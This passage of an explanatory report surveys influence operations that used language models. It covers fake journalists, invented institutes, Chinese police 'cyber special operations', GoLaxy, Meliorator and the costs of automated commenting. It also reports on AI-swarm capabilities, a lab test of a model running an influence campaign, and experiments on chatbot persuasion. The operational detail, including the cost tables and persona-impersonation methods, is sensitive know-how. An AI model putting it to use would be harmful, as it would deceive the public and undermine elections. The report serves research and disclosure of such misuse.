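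An Iranian operation did the same on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, calls it "Bogus Bylines". The operators made up seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the articles ran in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Some were accepted by an editor, but at least one fake author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can publish without review. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client.

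Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have had much more trouble writing publishable articles (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). This is probably the clearest case of a model giving operators an ability they lacked, because an editor would reject awkward English but has no similar way to spot a false name.

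Russian operators have also invented whole institutions, though they used little AI to create them. The International Burke Institute called itself an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Its website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, among others, as members. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people. A paper on migration, for example, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used language models mainly to write social media posts pointing readers to the site. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not tell what they knew.

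The other invented institution, the Social Research Center, employed real researchers. It claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, and operators in Russia appear to have managed it through a persona named "Mia Clark". Antoniuk reports that the staff in Latin America apparently did their research in good faith and wrote much of what the center published. The wider operation, which OpenAI nicknamed "Dark Clark", tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

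### A refused plan and the "cyber special operations"

The most detailed evidence about a state's own operators comes from one ChatGPT account, whose user OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister that month.

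The draft plan had six parts:

1. Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi.
2. Attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents.
3. Stir up complaints about the cost of living through fake accounts and by recruiting Japanese internet users.
4. Accuse her of far-right sympathies.
5. Stoke anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China.
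6. Spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report that described a campaign already under way. The report covered the first five parts of the plan and left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support.

OpenAI saw the request, the refusal and the status report directly. Its investigators also found posts carrying an unusual hashtag named in the report, and OpenAI inferred from them that the campaign had run. The memes they found did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The refusal kept the company's product out of the planning but did not stop the campaign, which apparently went ahead without it within two weeks. YouTube videos attacking Takaichi had single-digit views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese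 art-sharing site, had 108. The surviving posts may understate the campaign's reach, since the user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations". Other status reports described a much larger programme, aimed mostly at critics of the Communist Party. According to one, 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence operations across Chinese and foreign platforms, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. They described millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones, through thousands of accounts. The user's province might not be typical, so multiplying its 300 operators by mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments, which gives over 9,000, is not a reliable national estimate. The estimate of 448 million fifty-cent posts has the same weakness, because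 it scaled up figures from one district. OpenAI says only that the programme has "at least hundreds" of staff.

These teams apparently did much of their AI work on their own machines. The user wrote that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. The updates mention using AI for monitoring, profiling targets, translating and writing content. OpenAI could not confirm any of this.

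Outside evidence supports some of the claims about dissidents better than others. The user described faking the death of the activist Jie Lijian with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America reported in 2023 that such material was spreading. The user also claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, but OpenAI could not establish why. Only the user's word supports the claims that operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America, and that they forged documents from an American county court to try to get a social media account removed. The user attributed the forgery story to a Chinese security official who said the attempt was never completed, and that admission makes the story a little more credible than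 a boast.

According to one update, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from the operation's own accounts.

### Reporting to the boss

Several of these disclosures came about because operators used ChatGPT to write progress reports. The Chinese police user had it edit them for months. The people behind Sneer Review used it to write internal performance reviews, as Neowin reported. Such reports were the main use in the Dark Clark operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most instances OpenAI did not see the Russians use its models to create campaign material. Linvill told NPR that the "underlings" had wanted a shortcut, as many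 office workers do, and that it helped get them caught.

Influence operators have also used language models to prepare pitches to clients. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, had ChatGPT translate a list of services Rybar could offer. These included running X and Telegram accounts and a bilingual website posing as investigative journalism about Africa. Other prompts concerned proposals to set up a team to interfere in an African election and to inflame protests in Madagascar. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals, so the documents are evidence of what Rybar's people hoped to sell.

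This paperwork needs the same caution as the tweet counts that South Korean agents reported to their supervisors. Operators want their work to look effective, and they know that their readers can't easily check. OpenAI told NPR that the Russians behind Dark Clark took credit for events they had not caused. But investigators found all five TikTok channels mentioned in the Philippine firm's sales pitch. Claims about what an operation built are generally easier to check than claims about what it achieved, and they have held up better in these cases.

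### How far the campaigns spread

OpenAI rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who later joined OpenAI, published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The rating depends only on how far an operation's message travels, not on how many posts it produces.

| Category | What has happened | Operations that OpenAI placed there |
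|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays on one platform, with no spread beyond the operation's own activity | Chinese tariff cartoons |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms, but few real people pick it up | Pro-Marcos comments |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end), Rybar (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream news outlets carry it | Manuel Godsin's articles (low end) |
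| 5 | A prominent person responds to it or repeats it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action | None |

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report rated above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The later ratings are higher, but there is little sign that better text is the reason. Ben Nimmo told KQED in 2024 that AI could increase the volume of material and improve translation but could not solve the main problem of distribution.

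The Rybar case comes close to a test of that view. A user got seven tweets from ChatGPT with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views. The least successful, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The tweets had the same author, model and prompt, so the accounts probably explain most of the gap in views. They may not explain all of it, since the larger account got about one view for every four followers and the smaller one about one for every fifteen. The tweets also differed in wording, and six are too few to separate the effect of the wording from that of the account. Even so, anyone with Rybar's followers could have got a large audience for tweets written by hand.

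The campaigns that reached the most people did so through others who did not know they were helping. NPR reported that OpenAI found the October 2026 operations reached more people by placing stories in established outlets than by running fake accounts. One outlet that carried the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk, whereas the same operation's social media comments attracted few views. Probably far fewer than two million people read the articles, though.

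OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the highest rating it has given, because of a chain of events in three countries. In a memo, the operators claimed that they wrote to Peruvian schools in May 2026 from an email address that seemed to belong to a regional education authority. They said they persuaded some schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. A Polish outlet then covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Public records can confirm the school event, the Polish article and the politician's response. The claim that a hoax started these events comes from the operators' memo, and they sometimes took credit for other people's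 work. Their account is consistent enough to be probable, but the rating depends partly on their honesty.

In 2024 OpenAI rated the reach of a Russian operation called "Stop News" as Category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have agreed to share its material. It later lowered that estimate, acknowledging that VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers had shown these partnerships were probably fictional. Follower counts can also mislead. In another operation, the only account with a large following, 17,000, had posted for three days in 2014 under a different name and then gone silent for almost ten years. OpenAI warns that such accounts are often stolen, so their followers may never have chosen to follow the new owner.

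The scale is also a poor measure of harassment. Nine insulting replies to one dissident would rate very low on it, but they may still have the effect their senders intend. The Chinese police user claimed that some targets had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not verify this, and several of the named accounts were still active in November 2025. A useful measure of a campaign to silence a few dozen critics would track what those people stopped saying, but no published rating does.

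### What the disclosures leave out

An AI company sees only misuse of its own products, and only the cases it catches, so published cases overrepresent careless operators and those who use chatbots for paperwork. Suppose three ministries each want two hundred fake commenters to praise their dams. The first uses ChatGPT carelessly and asks it to write the monthly progress report. The second uses it only for short, harmless-looking comments, and the third runs an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI has a good chance of finding the first, some chance of finding the second and almost none of finding the third. The Chinese police files suggest that running open-weight models in-house is common in at least one large state programme, but the evidence comes from one user who also kept going back to ChatGPT.

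When an operator uses several companies' models, each company has only part of the record. The user behind the Manuel Godsin articles asked ChatGPT to write image instructions for Gemini, Google's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024 ran an influence operation later disclosed by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The two companies connected the cases only because both had published details. Adding the companies' case counts together would count this actor twice and miss any actor that neither had caught.

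Google's account is more cautious than OpenAI's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that actors from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and other material, including printed posters. Google had not found any of the text or images that influence operators made with Gemini in public use, and it saw no breakthrough in what AI let them do. The operators may have discarded the material, or Google may have missed it. Searching for exact copies can find a tweet, but would miss a printed poster or an article that someone rewrote before publishing. Google also monitors the open internet, where it found a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload using what was probably cloned audio of real journalists' voices. This monitoring can find campaigns that used other companies' models, but it seldom shows which model they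 used.

Unlike AI companies, social media companies see the accounts but not the prompts. In May 2024, Meta announced that it had removed six influence campaigns. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reported that one, based in China, targeted Sikhs with AI-generated images of floods in Punjab and of a political leader's assassination in Canada. Microsoft's analysts wrote that spring that Spamouflage had spread probably faked audio of Terry Gou, a businessman who had withdrawn from Taiwan's presidential race, endorsing another candidate. OpenAI began investigating the Godsin articles after receiving a lead from Meta.

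Companies' choices about what to investigate and publish also matter. OpenAI and Google are American, and OpenAI's June 2026 report says its mission includes disrupting "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", though the company has also exposed campaigns from Israel and the Philippines. OpenAI had a stake in that report's subject, since its business depends on building data centres and one of the campaigns opposed them. It calls the debate over electricity prices legitimate, rates the tariff campaign at the bottom of the scale, and published screenshots that outsiders can compare with posts on X. Even so, reporting foreign opposition to data centres gives the industry an argument against sincere local critics, so independent confirmation would be more useful here than in most cases.

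Independent researchers have found campaigns that no AI company had announced. In 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. It named the network PRISONBREAK after the accounts' posts about Israel's bombing of Tehran's Evin prison that June, which included an AI-generated video of the strike. Citizen Lab concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. In 2024, researchers at Clemson University found more than 460 X accounts that had used AI tools to help produce roughly 650,000 messages. Many of the messages praised Rwanda's President Paul Kagame before that year's election, though this doesn't prove that his government ordered them.

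These researchers started from public posts, so they missed anything that was never posted, and they had no memos showing who was in charge. A finished post or video often reveals little about how it was made. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as Russia-linked and likely AI-generated.

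## How much does automation change the scale and cost?

Running a commenting operation involves monitoring what people are saying, choosing which posts to answer, writing comments, posting them from accounts that look genuine, responding to replies, and reporting the results to whoever is paying. In the operations that OpenAI exposed, people mostly used language models for the writing and reporting. How much that saves depends on whether writing was the hard part.

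Monitoring is the easiest job for the dam ministry to automate, because software has long been able to alert a clerk whenever somebody mentions the valley. People have usually chosen the targets, although a model can now sort posts by subject and hostility. A script can publish comments at set times, but somebody must replace believable accounts as the platform removes them. Few operators seem to leave replies entirely to software, although current models could write them. Any system that counts posts automates part of the reporting.

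### Software for managing commenters

Chinese companies sell products for most of these jobs. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) examines the country's "public sentiment" industry using company websites, procurement records and leaked documents. In 2016 a central government directive made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to "public opinion incidents", roughly meaning online criticism that threatens to spread. An incident that escalates can damage an official's career, so hospitals, courts, universities, tax bureaus, police and propaganda departments all buy monitoring services. Many companies compete for the business, and none dominates.

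Some of them also sell systems for running commenters. One, called "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, set the time and place of comments and track activity across several sites. Another, from Beijing Wisdom Star, mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. Such products automate the supervisor's work more than the commenter's. In Hengyang in 2008, officials had to divide a quota of 1,000 replies among counties and bureaus themselves. With this software, one person could presumably do that in minutes and see who had fallen behind. Commenters are also plentiful, since the Communist Youth League organises 20 million part-time volunteers.

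Ohlberg found that most systems in use still depend on human operators, and that fully autonomous ones seem to be largely in testing. Her sources may understate what the military and intelligence services have, because those services rarely publish details of what they buy. She expects generative AI to matter most outside China, where few of the state's commenters write the local language well. Even small cities with little international exposure now want suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts there. A model can write the posts in good English, but the city still needs accounts that Facebook won't remove.

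### What GoLaxy advertised and what it ran

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tried to automate nearly the whole sequence. In 2025, Goldstein and Benson began releasing a leaked archive of the company's internal papers through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, of all 399 pages.

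The archive includes a pitch, apparently written for senior leaders of the academy, for a system called GoPro. GoLaxy said that more than 50 staff had worked on the system, that it collected data from eight million sources, and that China's Ministry of State Security and military units already used parts of it. According to the pitch, GoPro could follow political events, identify the people behind them, generate material suited to each audience and distribute it through automated accounts. The pitch treats Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as recent and mentions a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state, who went there in March 2022. GoLaxy therefore probably finished it before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so it may not describe a modern conversational system.

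The evidence that the system worked is strongest for monitoring. The files contain a finished report on online opinion in Taiwan, which tracked 634,448 items during one week of the presidential campaign in late 2023. They also show a database with 170 detailed profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. The only evidence for targeting is GoLaxy's own claim that it searched millions of Twitter users and found more than 3,000 participants and 100 opinion leaders connected with two political events. No outsider has checked whether it picked the right people.

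There is much less evidence for the fake accounts. One project was a plan to create at least 100 virtual personas that could interact in Mandarin, English and Hoklo, a language widely spoken in Taiwan, and would follow ten scripted scenarios. The pitch advertises hundreds of automated accounts run from a single dashboard. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute four accounts to the company, two of which GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended under their own names. Ohlberg adds that researchers thought the accounts in the files were at an early stage of development.

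Benson and Goldstein have drawn a stronger conclusion. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*, Benson argues that experts used to think cost, scale and labour constrained propaganda, and that the GoLaxy discovery showed those limits "no longer apply". But GoLaxy's own staff described building believable accounts in bulk as a bottleneck, and Ohlberg finds signs that they had trouble on Facebook and were short of money. GoLaxy was asking for support, so it may have exaggerated the shortage, but its boasts about GoPro are doubtful for the same reason.

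Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that The New York Times confirmed GoLaxy's influence campaigns with current and former US officials. GoLaxy denied creating a bot network or doing any work on elections, according to the Taipei Times (2025), but the denial of election work is hard to reconcile with a weekly report on Taiwan's presidential candidates. The company also removed references to its government work from its website. The documents show a large monitoring business that was trying to add automated persuasion, but there is little public evidence of how far it got. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Defense One that it was still unclear whether AI made influence operations more effective.

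### Letting software choose

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to court documents, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, Russia's state broadcaster, led the development of the software that ran the accounts. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later set up an organisation that used it, with the Kremlin's approval and money. One account, "Ricardo Abbott", claimed to live in Minneapolis and posted a video of President Putin discussing Poland's borders.

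The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with American, Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes how the software, called Meliorator, worked. An operator chose a type of persona, and the program added details such as a location, political opinions and sometimes an AI-generated photograph. Operators called these identities "souls" and assigned them "thoughts", which were preset actions such as liking, sharing or commenting on a post. Some accounts had full profiles and posted their own material, while others had almost empty profiles and only liked posts. The software could answer private messages, but operators generally avoided this because replies would have to come in real time. They therefore used Meliorator mainly to create accounts and automate preset actions. It worked only on X, though parts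 of the code referred to Facebook and Instagram.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that let a language model make more of the decisions. The service ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. It gave each persona a political position and showed Claude posts by real people. Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore each post, and wrote the comments and the instructions for image generators. Suppose Marta belonged to this network and a farmer posted about his mother. Meliorator would have carried out whatever action an operator had assigned. Claude would have read the post and might have judged that a woman who complains about the buses would sympathise with the farmer and not mention the dam.

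The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operator seems to have preferred steady, moderate political comment to sudden popularity, so the lack of viral posts doesn't show that the service failed its clients. The number of interactions isn't evidence of success either, since an account can leave thousands of comments that nobody reads. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but could not confirm that any government had paid for them.

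### One site before and after AI

Researchers can rarely compare an operation with and without a language model. They could do so with DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until about 20 September 2023, it copied articles from other sites almost word for word, and after that it used a model to rewrite them. The change was easy to date because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by accident, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

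In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles per day after the switch as it had in its busier period earlier that year. They used the busier period as the baseline because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain.

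Faster writing alone can't explain the increase, because copying an article takes almost no time. The model probably helped in other ways. Leaked notes show that it scored articles for importance, which may have helped the operators decide what to publish. It could also translate Russian state media and add a political slant to mainstream reports, so the site no longer needed sources that already shared its views. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else inside the operation, such as its staff or budget, may have changed at the same time.

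They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. Their main measure is entropy, which is low when an article covers one topic and higher when it mixes several. A program estimates the share *p* of an article that belongs to each topic, and the article's entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all topics. An article entirely about Ukraine scores 0, and one split evenly between Ukraine and crime scores about 0.69 using natural logarithms. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

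This measure may be a poor guide to the breadth of the whole site, because it averages the mixture of topics within each article. A newspaper with one article purely about football, another purely about tax and a third purely about war would score 0. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of greater breadth. A separate analysis found that after the switch, the site's articles were more likely to be about guns, crime and international news, and less likely to be about domestic American news. The October 2023 attack on Israel came just after the switch and could explain some of the change, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

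To test persuasion, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and asked how far the readers agreed with each article's main claim. The analysis included 880 people. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the website about equally credible in both cases. These results suggest that rewriting by AI did not make the propaganda noticeably less persuasive, but they don't show that it helped. The model was an early one, since one article credited OpenAI's GPT-3.

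Most of these articles were background, meant to make the site look genuine when it published invented stories, such as one that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated that story, including members of the US Congress. Automation gave the operators more ordinary-looking news to publish around such stories, but the study doesn't show that it made the stories spread further.

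### What 448 million comments would cost

Suppose a government wanted a model to write 448 million posts a year, the number King and colleagues extrapolated from one Chinese district. Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text often about the length of a short word. Assume that each post is 50 tokens long, and that the government pays $0.50 per million tokens the model reads and $2 per million it writes. These prices are illustrative, since real ones vary widely between models.

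The comments total 22.4 billion tokens, which would cost $44,800 to generate. The remaining cost depends on how much text the model has to process before writing them.

| Task | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Write comments in batches of 50 | 10 tokens of instructions per comment | about $47,000 |
| Write each comment as an answer to a particular post | 500 tokens of instructions and context | about $157,000 |
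| Answer as a persona that remembers past exchanges | 5,000 tokens of history and context | about $1.2 million |
| Read 80 billion posts to find targets | 50 tokens per post | $2 million |
| Keep the accounts going | 123,000 accounts posting 10 times a day, each replaced monthly at $10 | about $14.7 million |

The last row is the least certain because the price and lifetime of an account are guesses. If an account cost $1 instead of $10, the total would be about $1.5 million, still nine times the cost of writing ordinary replies. The model could also cost ten times as much as assumed without changing the broad result. A government running an open-weight model on its own computers would pay for machines and electricity instead of tokens.

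The saving in labour looks larger. If a person takes two minutes to write a comment, 448 million comments take nearly 15 million hours, or about 7,500 people working full time. But China already had the people to do this, since the Youth League's 20 million volunteers could produce that total by writing about 22 comments each per year. Automating comments in Chinese therefore saves the government little money. Automation matters more for comments in Japanese or Tagalog, because a provincial office might not find people to write them at any reasonable price. It could also let a small state or a marketing company produce as much as a large bureaucracy.

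The costs in the table don't include getting people to read the posts. Companies sell fake likes, views and comments, and NATO StratCom COE, a centre that studies strategic communications, found in its sixth annual test that such services remained widely available on major platforms. Bought views make a post look popular and may lead the platform to show it to more people, but they don't come from real readers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Turkish company that sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. It ran about 1,000 fake X accounts, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had spread into real communities.

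Most of the content in the nine influence operations that Anthropic described drew little or no genuine engagement. Content reached the most real people when state media distributed it. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station created and funded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The operator also had the model score staff articles and recommend which employees to keep. Automation made the newsroom cheaper to run, but the station's audience came from years of FM broadcasting.

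### How close are AI swarms?

If writing is cheap and accounts are the constraint, a government gains most from software that makes each account last longer and do more, as AI swarms would. In the version of their paper published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm by five capabilities, listed in the table below. They add that its agents keep memories, vary what they write and can work on several platforms. They present the harms to democracy as conditional, and describe thousands of personas under one operator and millions of small experiments on wording as possibilities.

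Parts of the definition have since been seen in real operations. The most striking case in Anthropic's 2026 account is a network it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators shared an agent with long-term memory files that held approved sources, banned words and standing instructions. One operator had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, those people did not realise they were talking to a machine. This is closer to Marta than anything in OpenAI's disclosures, although the operators belonged to an opposition movement, used a real person's identity and had a committee approve content.

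Two other operations relied on volume. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite news for about 70 invented websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. In September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions. In Bangladesh, one person wrote two programs, one that requested fabricated stories in fixed batches and one that scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed either operation.

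| Capability | What operators have done | What remains a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity and memory | Stored instructions and conversations in files that an agent reuses | Thousands of such personas under one operator |
| Shared goal, varied wording | Rewritten one story for many audiences from a central account | Agents that divide up the work among themselves |
| Real-time adaptation | Let a model choose how to react to a post, or hold a live chat | Agents that test many messages and spread the best ones |
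| Little human oversight | Left a fixed program to generate and schedule material | Agents that revise their methods without approval |
| Several platforms | Run accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Telegram | Nothing essential |

No published case combines all five at scale. The Bangladeshi program needed little supervision because it did the same thing every time, with little adaptation. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, so they show what the more inventive operators attempted but not how common these methods are.

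States have also used models in conversation, though the clearest example concerns spying. Anthropic describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who tried to recruit informants in Syria without knowing Arabic. The operator ran the conversations and used Claude to draft messages and translate replies.

Anthropic has also tested whether its Mythos Preview model could run an influence campaign on its own. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the tests, reports that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and did poorly at managing networks of personas and coordinating their posts. The version with full safety training refused the tasks from the start. Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and later models may not share its weaknesses.

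Even with a better model, an agent can only learn which message works if enough people see it. If one version of a dam comment gets replies from 1% of readers and another from 2%, the agent needs about 2,300 views of each to tell them apart reliably. The least successful of the Rybar tweets had 57 views. Forty small accounts could together reach 2,300 views by posting the same version, but investigators look first for identical posts from many accounts.

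## Does personalised conversation persuade people more?

Marta's ability to hold a conversation helps the dam ministry only if a conversation changes more minds than an ordinary post does. Knowing the farmer's age, politics and worries might make the conversation more persuasive. Researchers have tested both ideas in large experiments since 2024, nearly always with paid participants who agreed to chat with a model for a few minutes.

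### Conversation against a written message

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between their average rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to complete at least two rounds of messages and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven rounds and nine minutes, although their fee did not depend on staying.

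Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. A message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive than a single message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

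Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found instead that neither interactive exchanges nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their experiments were much smaller, and a small sample can easily miss a three-point gap.

### Size, training and prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared open-weight models of very different sizes, all given identical training for conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.8 points. Size made no reliable difference among models that AI companies had tuned in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers' fitted curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

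Hackenburg and colleagues then trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no significant difference. They also trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This added 2.3 points to open-weight models, which started from 7.3, but only about 0.6 to the companies' own models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rose from roughly 6 points to 9, which put it level with the older GPT-4o. A provincial office that runs models on its own computers, as the Chinese police user described, could therefore get close to the persuasiveness of a leading 2024 model. It would need a large stock of conversations with known effects on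 opinion, which is much harder to get than the model.

The model's instructions also affected how much it persuaded people. The researchers tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens and draws out personal experience. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

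Personal information added the least to persuasion. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than one point in any experiment.

### More claims, and more false ones

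The number of factual claims in a conversation probably explains much of this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that a fact-checker could check, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the conditions they tested.

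Telling a model to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive, though. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on other models. The prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The training that made open-weight models more persuasive also made them about two percentage points less accurate. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who started out opposed, and that about 30% of the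 resulting claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that a model prompted to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones. For example, when asked about the dam, it might start with the published compensation rates and end with an invented study of fish stocks.

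Later experiments by some of the same researchers found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). If a government wants persuasion and doesn't mind errors, its false claims would therefore arouse little extra suspicion during the conversation, though a journalist who obtained the transcript might expose them later.

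### Against advertisements and expert persuaders

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters during real elections, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The model had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had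 spent years forming opinions about Trump.

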